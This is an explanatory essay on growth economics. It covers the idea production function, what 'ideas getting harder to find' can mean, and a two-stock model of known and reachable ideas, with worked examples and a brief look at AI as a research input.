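# Known ideas, reachable ideas and economic growth: whether ideas are getting harder to find and what AI changes

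## How economists describe the production of ideas

Growth economists study why output per person rises over decades and centuries. They often treat new ideas as the main cause and try to explain what determines how fast people find them. A common view is that ideas are getting harder to find because researchers made the easy discoveries first. A rival view is that discoveries make further discoveries possible. The two sides often use the same words for different quantities, so they need an equation to distinguish them.

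The emphasis on ideas goes back to the 1950s, when the economist Robert Solow studied the rise in American output per worker between 1909 and 1949. He calculated that extra capital, such as machines and buildings, accounted for one eighth of the rise, according to *Draft for comment*, an essay for the Roots of Progress website. Solow attributed the other seven eighths to technical change. Economists now call this residual total factor productivity (TFP), which measures output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. TFP is only a rough measure of ideas, because it also rises when firms organise work better, and a discovery doesn't affect it until people use it.

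### Why ideas can drive lasting growth

In this literature, an idea is a set of instructions for doing something with materials. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, gave the example of iron oxide. A century earlier its only visual use was as a pigment, but by 1990 manufacturers were putting it on plastic tape to make video recordings. Instructions are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of them leaves just as much for everyone else, whereas most goods are rival. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, points out that a million workers need a million computers, but a spreadsheet program has to be written only once for all of them to use it.

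Romer used an example to show how this affects production. Suppose a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers to make it. To double its output of storage, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. Now suppose the firm had also doubled the engineering time and designed a 30-megabyte drive instead. Two factories would then produce three times the original storage. Doubling all the inputs, including engineering time, more than doubles output, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

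Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, however many people share it, and on the amount of capital per person. Each additional machine per worker adds less to income than the one before, so capital alone cannot sustain growth. Growth can continue if research adds to the stock of ideas fast enough.

### The idea production function

The idea production function is the equation for the flow of new ideas. In its usual form, leaving out a constant that only sets the units, it is:

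new ideas per year = R^λ × A^φ

Here R is the research input, meaning the effective amount of research effort by people or machines. A is the knowledge stock, meaning the size of the set of ideas already known.

The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much the output of new ideas rises when more researchers work at the same time. Doubling research input doubles the number of new ideas if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.7 if λ = 0.75. Economists usually attribute a value below 1 to duplication, where several teams make the same discovery, and call this "stepping on toes". They have not agreed on a value for λ. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, use λ = 1 as their benchmark and suggest that a sudden doubling of research might cause more duplication than a gradual one.

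The exponent φ (phi) governs how past discoveries affect present ones. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2004) describes it as the net result of two opposing effects. Earlier ideas help later researchers, but people may also find the most obvious ideas first, leaving harder ones for later. φ is positive if the first effect is larger and negative if the second is. Quadrupling the stock of knowledge doubles each researcher's output of new ideas if φ = 0.5 and halves it if φ = −0.5.

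Past research affects how easy later research is, but the original researchers are not paid for this effect. Economists call it a research externality, or spillover. In Romer's example, an inventor with a patent on a widget can stop others from making widgets, but cannot stop them from studying the patent and learning something useful for the design of a "wodget".

### Romer's assumption and Jones's revision

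Romer set both exponents to 1. Knowledge then grows at a percentage rate proportional to the research input. A constant number of researchers sustains a constant growth rate, and a subsidy that permanently increases their number raises the growth rate permanently.

Part of the reasoning was that an engineer today gets more done than an equally educated engineer of a hundred years ago, because today's engineer can draw on a century of solved design problems. That supports a positive φ, but not a φ of exactly 1, which Romer chose largely for analytical convenience. Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model", and that whether research opportunities were petering out was an empirical question that his theory could not answer.

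Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, tested the assumption that growth is proportional to research input. The number of scientists and engineers in American research and development rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly 1 million in 1987, according to figures from the paper quoted in *Draft for comment*. Under that assumption, growth should have risen about fivefold, but nothing like that happened. Jones kept the structure of Romer's model but let φ be less than 1.

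That is strong evidence against φ = 1 for the economy as a whole, though it doesn't show how far below 1 the true value lies. As several economists argued in the late 1990s, φ might still equal 1 within each product line, with the extra researchers spread over a growing number of products.

### What the equation implies for long-run growth

Dividing the idea production function by A gives the growth rate of knowledge:

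growth rate of A = R^λ / A^(1−φ)

With φ below 1, a larger knowledge stock lowers the growth rate and a larger research input raises it. Growth is constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow at the same percentage rate. When research input grows at rate n, the top grows at λn. When knowledge grows at rate g, the bottom grows at (1−φ)g. Setting the two equal gives:

g = λn / (1−φ)

An economy growing at this rate is on a balanced growth path, a long-run path on which every quantity grows at a constant rate. As long as n is positive, the economy moves towards this path. If knowledge grows faster than g, the bottom of the fraction grows faster than the top, so the growth of knowledge slows. If knowledge grows more slowly than g, its growth speeds up.

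If λ = 1, φ = 0.5 and n = 1 percent, then g is 1 percent divided by 0.5, or 2 percent a year. Income per person also grows at 2 percent if it is proportional to the knowledge stock.

With n = 0 the formula gives a long-run growth rate of zero, but discovery does not stop. Suppose the knowledge stock A starts at 1 and grows at first by 2 percent a year, with research input fixed from then on. For φ = 0.5, the square root of A rises by 0.01 every year. After 100 years the square root is 2, so A is 4. The same number of researchers now finds twice as many ideas a year as at the start, but the growth rate has halved to 1 percent because the stock is four times as large. After 300 years the growth rate is 0.5 percent, although ideas are arriving faster still.

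A shrinking research input is worse, because Jones solves the equation for that case and finds that knowledge approaches a fixed ceiling. With the same exponents and initial growth of 2 percent, the three cases compare as follows.

| Growth of research input | Knowledge stock after 100 years (start = 1) | Growth rate after 100 years | Very long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 7.4 | 2% | Growth stays at 2% |
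| 0 | 4.0 | 1% | Growth fades towards zero, but knowledge has no ceiling |
| −1% a year | 2.7 | about 0.5% | Knowledge approaches a ceiling of 4 |

Economists call this semi-endogenous growth, because growth comes from research but lasts only while research input keeps growing. If people do the research, long-run growth requires a growing population, since the share of people who work as researchers cannot rise forever. Edmund Phelps and William Nordhaus derived much the same result in the 1960s, and Nordhaus called it "peculiar", as Jones notes in a short history of the subject. A larger share of researchers makes the economy permanently richer but does not permanently raise its growth rate. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about saving and research intensity. It also shows that the innovation process can itself make an economy unstable, so the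 economy is not guaranteed to reach a balanced growth path in every such model.

Knowledge growth can take decades or centuries to approach its long-run rate. If knowledge is growing at 2 percent a year and its long-run rate is 1 percent, Jones calculates that growth takes 41 years to fall halfway to that rate with φ = 0, and about two centuries with φ = 0.8. Over such periods, other sources of growth can matter more than population. In the same paper, Jones roughly estimates that population growth has contributed only 0.3 percentage points of the 2 percent annual growth in US income per person since the 1950s. Most of the rest comes from increases in schooling and in the share of people doing research, which can't continue indefinitely.

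### Three meanings of "harder to find"

The phrase "ideas are getting harder to find" can mean that each researcher finds fewer new ideas in a year. With λ = 1, the number of new ideas per researcher is A^φ, so as knowledge grows this number falls if φ is negative and rises if φ is positive. If researchers duplicate some of each other's work, λ is less than 1. Then, on a balanced growth path with growing research input, ideas per researcher rise only if λ and φ add up to more than 1.

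It can also mean that each researcher adds less to the growth rate. Economists define research productivity as the growth rate divided by research input. When λ = 1, research productivity equals A^(φ−1), which falls as knowledge grows if φ is below 1.

For any φ between 0 and 1, research productivity falls while each researcher finds more new ideas. In the economy with 2 percent growth, the number of researchers doubles over 70 years and the knowledge stock quadruples. Each researcher then finds twice as many new ideas a year as a researcher did at the start, but research productivity has halved, because it takes twice as many researchers to produce the same 2 percent growth. *Draft for comment* compares this to a sales team. Five people each sell $1 million a year in a firm that doubles its sales annually. A year later, ten people each sell $1 million, and the firm's sales are still doubling.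 Dividing the growth rate by the headcount would suggest that productivity had halved, though each salesperson sells as much as before.

Bloom and colleagues report sharply falling research productivity in many American industries, measured as the growth rate per researcher. They define an idea as something that raises productivity by a constant percentage, so "fewer ideas per researcher" means the same as "less growth per researcher." They grant that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a commentary on the paper, questions why percentage growth should be the benchmark at all. Percentage growth is clearly the right benchmark for judging whether steady growth requires ever more research, but it is a poor guide to whether the individual researcher is finding less.

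That is hard to establish from productivity data because ideas have no natural unit. Using TFP as the measure of A, Jones estimates φ at roughly −2 for the American economy, in which case both claims hold. But if TFP rises only with the sixth root of the number of ideas, the same data fit φ = 0.5. In that case, each researcher is finding more ideas than before, but each idea is worth less.

The third meaning is that fewer ideas remain within reach relative to those already known. Writers often wrongly assume that this follows from the other two. For example, Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, describe any φ below 1 as a sign that ideas are becoming "fished-out". But a φ below 1 could equally reflect a shortage of reachable ideas or the years of study that a researcher now needs before reaching the frontier of a field. The idea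 production function cannot distinguish these explanations, because it contains only one stock, the knowledge stock A, and every effect of past research passes through one fixed exponent. It also does not allow for research that brings new ideas within reach. Stating the third meaning exactly requires a model with a second stock, opportunity (B), which is the size of the set of ideas that are reachable but not yet found. The claim is then that the ratio B/A is falling.

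The research input in the growth formula need not be human. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) applies the formula to AI research. It calculates the growth of research input as an average of the growth in human labour, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI models, each weighted by its share of spending. Clancy explains in *What if we could automate invention?* that machines differ from human researchers because a larger economy can build more machines, whereas its population does not grow faster merely because it is richer. If machines supply the research input, does long-run growth still depend on the number of people? And does it matter whether the machines work through ideas already within reach or bring new ones within reach?

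## A model of known and reachable ideas

A model with two stocks needs a rule for which unknown ideas are within reach. The economist Ola Olsson proposed a geometric rule in *Knowledge as a Set in Idea Space* (2000). He treated each idea as a point in a space and knowledge as a region of that space. Researchers make new ideas by mixing old ones, so an idea is reachable if it lies between known ideas. Olsson built a long-run model of research on this rule in *Technological Opportunity and Growth* (2005). In that model, research uses up opportunity in the short run and renews it in the long run.

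Jakub Growiec and Ingmar Schumacher later combined Olsson's sets with growth equations like those Jones uses, in *Technological opportunity, long-run growth, and convergence* (2012). Their *Appendix to Technological Opportunity, Long-Run Growth, and Convergence* defines the sets exactly.

### The sets

In Growiec and Schumacher's version, the space has many dimensions, each representing a characteristic of an idea. The distance between two ideas is the length of the straight line between them. The size of a set is its volume, or its area in two dimensions.

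The knowledge set contains every known idea, and its volume is the knowledge stock A. The set is compact, meaning it has a finite extent and includes its own edge, and connected, meaning it forms a single piece. It contains a small ball around the origin, called the set of ignorance, which stands for natural ability and instinct. At the beginning of time, the knowledge set consisted only of this ball.

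A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points never leaves the set. A disc is convex and a crescent is not. The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it. In the plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the set. Growiec and Schumacher call the convex hull of the knowledge set the current paradigm. The opportunity set is everything inside the hull that nobody knows yet, so its volume is:

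opportunity B = volume of the hull − A

Incremental research mixes two ideas from the edge of the knowledge set. The new idea is α times one of them plus (1 − α) times the other, with α between 0 and 1, so it lies on the straight line between them. The two ideas must be within a fixed distance of each other, and the mixture must not already be known. Incremental research doesn't change the hull, so it reduces opportunity by the same volume it adds to knowledge.

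A discovery is an isolated point outside the hull. Olsson assumes that people make discoveries unintentionally. A discovery has no volume, and it has no use until someone connects it to existing knowledge. Radical research makes this connection, represented by a straight line from the discovery to a point on the edge of the knowledge set. The line has no volume, so A doesn't change. But the hull expands to include the line, and the unknown space it newly encloses counts as opportunity.

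Penicillin is one of Growiec and Schumacher's examples. In 1928 Alexander Fleming noticed that a mould was destroying the bacteria on a plate. His penicillin was too weak and unstable to treat infections in people, but it opened a line of research, and Chain, Florey and Heatley later turned it into a usable drug. Similarly, the first camera took eight hours to make a picture, and decades of small improvements made it useful. In the 2012 paper, Growiec and Schumacher liken radical research to basic science and incremental research to applied research.

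A discovery can involve facts that people already know. Growiec and Schumacher say that radical innovation occurs when people find an economic use for a known class of phenomena. They borrow Jones's example of silicon dioxide, which was sand on the beach for thousands of years before it became the basis of computer chips. For ideas in the knowledge set, "known" therefore has to mean something like "known to be useful".

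These cases explain the distinction but cannot test it, because people recognise an invention as radical only after seeing how much work followed from it. Some cases also fit the model badly. In the model, radical research adds nothing to productivity directly. Growiec and Schumacher mention MP3 music encoding as an invention that opened many opportunities, but a format that shrinks music files is also useful immediately.

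### An example in the plane

Suppose ideas have only two dimensions, and the knowledge set is a square running from 0 to 2 on both axes, with its upper right quarter missing. Its area is 3. A rubber band around this L shape would cut across the missing quarter from (2,1) to (1,2) and enclose an area of 3.5. Opportunity is therefore a triangle with an area of 0.5. One reachable idea in it is (1.25, 1.25), the midpoint of the known ideas (1.5, 1) and (1, 1.5).

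Someone then makes a discovery at (4,0), and radical research joins it by a line to the known idea at (2,0). The hull now has corners at (0,0), (4,0), (1,2) and (0,2), and its area is 5. Knowledge is still 3, so opportunity has risen to 2. Researchers can mix (3,0), on the new line, with (2,1), on the old edge, to get (2.5, 0.5), which was outside the old hull.

Next, incremental research fills the original triangle. That adds 0.5 to knowledge and takes 0.5 from opportunity.

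| Stage | Knowledge A | Area of hull | Opportunity B | Opportunity ratio B/A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| After the discovery and radical research | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.67 |
| After incremental research of 0.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.43 |
| Same incremental research, but no discovery | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |

A discovery farther from the known ideas adds more to opportunity. If this one had been at (3,0), half as far away, it would have added 0.5 instead of 1.5.

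In the last row of the table, the knowledge set has become convex, which means that every mixture of two known ideas is also a known idea, so incremental research can't add anything new. Olsson describes this as the point where normal science has exhausted scientific opportunity, and concludes that only paradigm shifts can prevent diminishing returns to research. Knowledge stops at 3.5 however many researchers there are. This limit is harsher than the one in Jones's model, where a constant number of researchers can keep adding to knowledge forever.

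The limit on how far apart two mixed ideas can be only slows this down. Mixing nearby ideas fills in the inner corner of the L, the new edge allows more such mixing, and the remaining gap shrinks towards nothing. The definitions also imply that the first advance in knowledge had to start with a discovery, because the set of ignorance is a ball, which is convex.

Growiec and Schumacher define the difficulty of research as the distance from the origin to the nearest point where known ideas border reachable ones. In the example, this distance starts at 1.4, measured to the inner corner at (1,1), and rises to 2 once researchers have made the discovery and filled the triangle. The geometry allows the distance to fall, although Growiec and Schumacher state that it never does. A discovery off a neglected side of the knowledge set can open up work close to the origin.

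### Why research moves in cycles

Olsson (2001), in *Why Does Technology Advance in Cycles?*, argues that radical research is costly and risky, so it isn't worth doing while incremental research is very profitable. As incremental research gradually fills the gaps in the knowledge set, profits and income growth fall towards zero. Radical research becomes profitable only when opportunities for incremental research have nearly run out. It then enlarges the hull, which makes incremental research profitable again and starts a new cycle.

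All researchers switch at once because Olsson assumes constant returns to research effort, which is λ = 1 in the idea production function. A researcher's potential earnings then don't depend on how many others are doing the same kind of work. Suppose a year of radical research is worth $200,000, while a year of incremental research is worth $500,000 at the start of a paradigm but less as the gaps fill. Everyone does incremental research until its value falls to $200,000, and then everyone switches to radical research.

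Growiec and Schumacher (2007), in an earlier version of their paper under the same title, call this result unconvincing, because radical innovations occur somewhere in the world even while other people do incremental work. They instead set λ below 1, so an extra person adds far more to an almost empty line of research than to a crowded one. It is then always worthwhile to have some people doing each kind of work. Their model can still produce cycles for some parameter values, so cycles don't require everyone to switch together.

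In Olsson's 2005 model, a larger research workforce has an ambiguous effect on short-run growth but makes paradigm shifts more frequent in the long run. That fits the mechanism, since more researchers use up a given amount of opportunity sooner. As evidence for the cycles, the 2001 paper reports some support for a link between intense radical innovation and poor economic growth. Even a firm link would not establish the cause, because a slump could push firms into risky projects for other reasons, such as weak demand for their existing products.

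New opportunities might also stop appearing. Garfagnini and Strulovici (2012), in *Social Learning and Innovation Cycles*, place technologies on a line that starts at zero and has no end. In each period a new generation chooses one technology to try, without knowing how well any untried technology will work. Trying something within the range that earlier generations explored costs nothing extra. Going beyond that range adds a cost that rises faster than the distance.

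This model also has cycles. Each trial inside the explored range leaves less to learn there, until going beyond the range looks better. The cycles eventually stop when a radical attempt fails so badly that the next generation would need an enormous and expensive leap to make up for it. That generation stays inside the explored range and learns nothing about what lies beyond, so the generation after it has no better reason to leap. This happens partly because each generation lives for only two periods and ignores the benefits to later ones. In Olsson's model, running out of opportunity is enough to make radical research attractive again, but Garfagnini and Strulovici conclude that sustaining it in the long run requires outside intervention.

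### What distance and volume could mean

Measuring the volume of the knowledge set requires choosing its axes. Olsson's axes are the "dimensions of human thinking". Franz illustrates them with three dimensions in *Big Ideas or Specialization*, a paper on why teams of inventors have grown. Each idea gets a score for how far it relies on each of complex, labour and mechanical thinking, though Franz considers it practically impossible to score every idea this way.

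The scale on each axis matters too. Changing an axis's units, as from metres to feet, multiplies A and B by the same factor and leaves the opportunity ratio unchanged, but other changes of scale can alter it. Squaring both coordinates in the L-shaped example would keep the known ideas in the same order along each axis, but A would become 7 and B would become 4.5. The opportunity ratio would rise from 0.17 to 0.64, although the ideas themselves had not changed. A particular value of the ratio therefore means little until people agree on the scales.

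Distance is easier to approximate than volume. *Guiding Data-Driven Design Ideation by Knowledge Distance* (2022) treats two technologies as close if designing them requires similar knowledge, and uses patents to measure this. Franz interprets distance as the breadth of expertise an idea requires, so a team can cross a distance too great for one person. The paper scores each citation from one American patent to another. A citation within the same patent class scores 1, and one to an entirely different category, such as from chemicals to computers, scores 4.

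Franz found that the longest distance cited by the average American patent rose from about 2.5 in 1975 to 3.0 in 1989, and concluded that inventors were having bigger ideas. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a patent with more citations is more likely to include a distant one by chance. For inventors working alone, the average distance per citation rose only from 1.86 in 1975 to 1.94 in 1995, while the total distance per patent rose from 7 to 19, which implies that their patents went from roughly four citations each to ten.

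Scores of this kind measure how far apart two patents are, but they don't locate a hull or give the volume inside it. A count of concepts comes closer to measuring A. *The Innovation Paradox* (2023) reports that the total number of technological concepts has grown linearly, while new concepts have become less original. Concepts that nobody has had are harder to count. *Technological Opportunities and Growth in the Natural Resource Sector* applies the same cycle to natural resources, where opportunity has a clearer physical meaning. It is the amount of resources that the current paradigm makes available, and incremental innovation runs it down.

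Distances may also change as people learn. *The mathematical structure of innovation* (2019) points out that once a technology with many components becomes a single component, an inventor can use it in one step instead of many. Regions of the space that were far apart become close. Olsson's geometry can't represent this effect because its points are fixed.

### Whether a mixture of two ideas is an idea

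The mixing rule makes most sense for things that come in quantities. A 25-megabyte disk drive is halfway between Romer's 20-megabyte and 30-megabyte drives, but it is much less clear what lies halfway between two different kinds of things, such as a disk drive and penicillin.

*Topological Void Analysis* (2026) applies the rule literally to documents. It uses a list of numbers to represent each document as a point in a space, then looks for inventions near the midpoint between two documents. The midpoint must have no existing document close to it. The two documents must also be relevant to the target field, be neither too similar nor too different, and share at least one technical term. The need for so many conditions suggests that an idea isn't promising just because it lies between two others. A gap may also be empty because nothing in it works.

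Garfagnini and Strulovici's model allows for that possibility. The expected payoff of an untried technology between two tried ones lies on the straight line between their payoffs. Its true payoff could be well above or below that line, and the uncertainty is greatest halfway between the two tried technologies. Filling a gap is therefore a gamble, whereas in Olsson's model it always adds to knowledge.

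Even if every mixture is an idea, researchers may not be able to use the whole hull. Olsson and Frey (2001) argue that combining ideas costs more when they are further apart, and that combinations of close ideas are the most profitable. Society also has to find the result acceptable. Some of the opportunity measured by B could therefore be unprofitable or forbidden, which would make B an overestimate of what researchers will pursue.

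### Why researchers work only at the frontier

The frontier is the boundary between known and reachable ideas, and Growiec and Schumacher assume that researchers can usefully improve only the ideas on it. Other economists measure opportunity by counting combinations. Twenty objects allow 1,048,576 selections, so by this measure research seems to have no practical limit. Growiec and Schumacher ask why anyone would combine everything, and quote the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who said that to create "consists precisely in not making useless combinations". They infer that incremental research would stop unless radical research kept pushing the frontier outwards.

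In the geometry, though, research stops because a mixture always lies between its ingredients, not because researchers work only at the frontier. If they could mix any known ideas, the hull would be no larger. For example, the ideas (1.8, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.8) both lie inside the L, away from its edge, and their midpoint, (1.3, 1.3), is in the same triangle of opportunity as before.

The disagreement with the economists who count combinations is therefore mainly about whether combining two ideas can produce something outside the hull. If it can, many useful combinations may remain even after the useless ones are excluded. There are about a million possible selections from 20 objects, so if one in a thousand were useful, they would give about a thousand new ideas.

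### The sets as a metaphor

Growiec and Schumacher describe the sets as "a metaphor of the evolution of human thought" and say that concepts such as technological opportunity are supposed to have real-world analogues. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that nobody can draw the axes, because their growth equations use only the two sizes, A and B, and not the shapes of the sets.

The equations take two properties from the geometric metaphor, but the metaphor is not evidence that real research has them. In the geometry, incremental research takes as much from opportunity as it adds to knowledge, and it never brings anything new within reach. Both properties follow from the definition of a convex hull. Either could fail in a laboratory, for example when a routine improvement to an instrument reveals something nobody was looking for. Growiec and Schumacher mention an alternative to the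 one-for-one rule, in which the change in opportunity depends on the ratio of radical to incremental innovation, but leave it for later research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a more recent growth model, drops the separation between the two kinds of research. In that model, any successful combination of ideas can open paths to further ones, and combining distant ideas opens at least as many as combining close ones.

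## How the ratio of opportunity to knowledge changes over time

Growiec and Schumacher turn the two sets into a pair of growth equations for the knowledge stock A and opportunity B. In plain notation, the equations are:

dA/dt = δ · E1^β · B^μ

dB/dt = γ · E2^β · A^ν − δ · E1^β · B^μ

Here dA/dt and dB/dt are the amounts by which A and B rise each year. E1 is the input to incremental research, and E2 is the input to radical research. The constants δ and γ set how productive each kind of research is. The exponent β plays the same role as λ in the one-stock equation.

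The other two exponents measure spillovers. The first, μ (mu), is how strongly opportunity helps incremental research. If μ = 0.5, quadrupling opportunity doubles what a given group of incremental researchers finds in a year. The second, ν (nu), is how strongly knowledge helps radical research. Growiec and Schumacher make it positive because, they argue, people who know more can turn more discoveries into radical innovations. In *Hierarchical Growth*, a related model of basic and applied research, Gersbach, Sorger and Amon (2009) add that applied work turns up unsolved problems and supplies basic researchers with new instruments.

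The incremental term appears in both equations with opposite signs, because incremental research takes from opportunity exactly what it adds to knowledge. Adding the equations together cancels it:

d(A + B)/dt = γ · E2^β · A^ν

A + B is the volume of the hull, and only radical research enlarges it.

Replacing B with A in the first equation gives Jones's idea production function, and also setting μ to 1 gives Romer's. Both are special cases in which the ratio of opportunity to knowledge stays constant.

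Growiec and Schumacher assume that μ and ν lie between 0 and 1, mainly to rule out explosive growth. They write in the appendix that they know of no evidence on whether incremental research becomes steadily easier or harder as opportunity expands, so any particular values of μ and ν are illustrative.

### When the ratio holds steady or rises

Suppose a fixed share of researchers does each kind of work and the total research input grows at rate n. Then E1 and E2 both grow at n. When a quantity is a product of powers, its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of its parts, each multiplied by its exponent. The yearly addition to knowledge therefore grows at βn plus μ times the growth rate of B. For A to grow at a constant rate, the yearly addition must grow as fast as A itself. Writing gA and gB for the growth rates of the two stocks gives:

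gA = βn + μ · gB

Radical research creates opportunity at a rate that grows at βn + ν · gA, while incremental research uses it up at a rate that grows at gA. The long-run behaviour of the ratio of opportunity to knowledge depends on which of these two rates would grow faster.

If μ = ν, they can grow together. Both stocks then grow at a single rate g, with g = βn + μg, so:

g = βn / (1 − μ)

This is Jones's growth formula with μ in place of φ, and the opportunity ratio B/A stays constant. To keep it constant, radical research must create 1 + B/A units of opportunity for every unit that incremental research uses up. One unit replaces what was used, and the other B/A units make opportunity grow as fast as knowledge.

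If μ is below ν, the creation of opportunity outgrows its use until the outflow hardly matters to B. In the long run gB is then simply βn + ν · gA. Putting that into the equation for gA gives:

gA = βn + μ(βn + ν · gA)

Collecting the terms in gA gives the two long-run rates:

gA = (1 + μ)βn / (1 − μν)

gB = (1 + ν)βn / (1 − μν)

Because ν is larger than μ, opportunity grows faster than knowledge and the ratio rises without limit. Researchers leave more and more reachable ideas unexplored. As in Jones's model, growth still depends on a growing research input, because both growth rates are zero when n is zero.

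### Why growth continues when the ratio falls

Growiec and Schumacher conclude that when μ exceeds ν, incremental research depletes opportunity faster than radical research can renew it, and growth stops. In their limit, B is zero and both stocks are constant.

That conclusion does not follow from their equations. The correction below is derived here and does not appear in their paper.

If opportunity fell to zero, B^μ would also be zero, so incremental researchers would find nothing and use up no opportunity. Radical research would continue, because its output depends on A and not on B. The second equation would reduce to dB/dt = γ · E2^β · A^ν, which is positive as long as anyone does radical research, so opportunity would immediately start rising again.

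A numerical example shows where B settles instead. Let μ = 0.8 and ν = 0.2, and choose units in which δ · E1^β and γ · E2^β both equal 1. If A is 100, radical research creates about 2.5 units of opportunity a year (100^0.2). If B is 10, incremental research uses up 6.3 units a year, so B falls. If B is 1, incremental research uses up only 1 unit a year, so B rises. B settles at about 3.2, where the inflow and outflow balance.

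If A grows to 10,000 while both research inputs grow in proportion to each other, the balancing level of B rises to 10. Knowledge is then 100 times as large and opportunity about three times as large, so the opportunity ratio falls from 0.032 to 0.001. Incremental researchers still have more opportunity to work with, even though the ratio has fallen.

In general, the balancing level of B is proportional to A^(ν/μ), so B grows at ν/μ times the rate of A. Since B becomes tiny compared with A, nearly all the growth of the hull is growth of knowledge, and the equation for A + B becomes approximately:

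dA/dt = γ · E2^β · A^ν

This is Jones's equation again, with ν in place of φ and with radical research as the only input. The long-run rates are:

gA = βn / (1 − ν)

gB = (ν/μ) · gA

The ratio falls forever while growth goes on. The next table compares the three possibilities for βn = 1 percent.

| μ | ν | Growth of A | Growth of B | B/A after 100 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.25% | 0.31% | 0.39 |
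| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2% | 2% | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.43% | 2.14% | 2.04 |

Knowledge grows fastest in the middle row, where the ratio is constant. Opportunity is abundant in the bottom row, but it helps incremental researchers only a little because μ is just 0.2.

The mistake is easiest to see in the 2007 version of the paper, where Growiec and Schumacher consider the ratio of incremental research output to radical research output. This ratio grows at μ · gB − ν · gA. If A and B grow at similar rates and μ is greater than ν, the expression is positive and incremental research gains on radical research. They infer that it will keep gaining until nothing is left. However, when the ratio of B to A shrinks, B is growing more slowly than A, which lowers the expression. Once B grows at ν/μ times the rate of A, the expression is zero and the two outputs stay in proportion.

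Gersbach and colleagues reach a similar result in a model with a constant population. The government pays for basic research, which produces ideas, and private firms turn each idea into a blueprint for one new product. If the government employs few enough basic researchers, firms develop every idea as soon as it appears. The pool of unused ideas then stays empty, but the economy keeps growing at a rate equal to the number of basic researchers multiplied by their productivity. Subsidies to applied research have no effect on that rate. The economy can grow without population growth because the model assumes stronger spillovers than Growiec and Schumacher's does. In both models, though, when researchers use opportunity as fast as it appears, the supply of new opportunity determines the growth rate.

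Opportunity can even shrink towards zero while knowledge grows. Growiec and Schumacher note that the two kinds of research could have different values of β. Suppose β is 0.75 for incremental research and 0.25 for radical research, both spillover exponents are 0.5, and n is 1 percent. Knowledge then grows by 0.5 percent a year while opportunity shrinks by 0.5 percent a year. Knowledge keeps growing because the rising number of incremental researchers makes up for the shrinking stock they draw on.

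If nobody does radical research, incremental research fills the hull in a finite time and growth stops. This is the exhaustion that Olsson described.

### Which kind of research holds growth back

The sign of μ − ν determines which kind of research limits knowledge in the long run. If β = 0.5, n = 2 percent (which keeps βn at 1 percent), μ = 0.8 and ν = 0.2, permanently doubling the number of radical researchers would eventually make the knowledge stock 54 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. Doubling the number of incremental researchers would add almost nothing. They would find more ideas at first, but opportunity would settle at a lower level, and their yearly output would fall back to what radical research supplies.

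With μ = 0.2 and ν = 0.8, the effects are roughly reversed. Doubling the number of incremental researchers eventually increases knowledge by 51 percent, but doubling the number of radical researchers increases it by only 9 percent, because most of the extra opportunity goes unused. This difference matters if machines speed up one kind of research more than the other.

Growiec and Schumacher suggest that a planner could correct an imbalance by continually moving researchers from the kind of research with larger spillovers to the kind with smaller ones. They leave open whether that would be worthwhile. Moving researchers fast enough would hold the ratio steady, but it wouldn't raise long-run growth.

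To keep the ratio stable when μ = 0.8 and ν = 0.2, the planner would have to let incremental research input grow only a quarter as fast as radical research input. Opportunity and knowledge would then both grow at 1.25 percent, but knowledge would grow that fast even if no researchers were moved. When μ = 0.2 and ν = 0.8, the planner would have to hold back radical research instead, and the growth of knowledge would fall from 1.43 percent to 1.25 percent. Moving researchers once can still make the economy permanently richer, but a falling ratio alone doesn't justify continuing to move them, and keeping the ratio stable is not a sensible goal.

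### Why falling research productivity does not reveal the ratio

On each of the long-run paths above, knowledge grows at a constant rate and research input grows at rate n. Research productivity is the growth rate of knowledge divided by research input, so it falls at rate n. If n is 2 percent a year, research productivity halves about every 35 years, whether the opportunity ratio is falling, constant or rising.

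Different pairs of exponents can produce the same growth rate, so we can't tell these situations apart from the growth rate alone. In every economy in the next table, βn is again 1 percent.

| μ | ν | Growth of A | Growth of B | Opportunity ratio B/A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 2% | 1.25% | Falls |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2% | 2% | Constant |
| 0.385 | 0.8 | 2% | 2.6% | Rises |

These paths would look identical to an economist who could observe only research input and knowledge, and fitting Jones's equation to any of them would give φ = 0.5. In the two-stock model, the estimated φ equals μ times gB/gA, so it depends on both the strength of the spillover and how fast opportunity grows relative to knowledge. A weak spillover from fast-growing opportunity can therefore give the same estimate as a strong spillover from slow-growing opportunity.

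This limits what anyone can conclude from the sharp falls in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* describes those findings as consistent with the view that past discoveries make the remaining problems harder, but they are equally consistent with a rising opportunity ratio. Growiec and Schumacher also warn that studies using a single equation for technology may make systematic errors because they leave out how opportunity changes.

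Neither research productivity nor the number of new ideas per researcher indicates whether B/A is rising or falling. With β = 0.5 and n = 2 percent, the number of new ideas each researcher finds per year falls over time both in the top row of the earlier table, where B/A falls, and in the bottom row, where B/A rises. With β close to 1, that number rises in every row.

The model suggests a better test. If the ratio is falling because μ is above ν, adding incremental researchers should have little lasting effect on knowledge, while adding radical researchers should have a large one. If the ratio is rising, adding incremental researchers should have the larger effect. The test would need a reliable way to classify research and enough time for opportunity to adjust. It would also have to separate the effect of the extra researchers from the effect of whatever led a government or firm to hire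 them.

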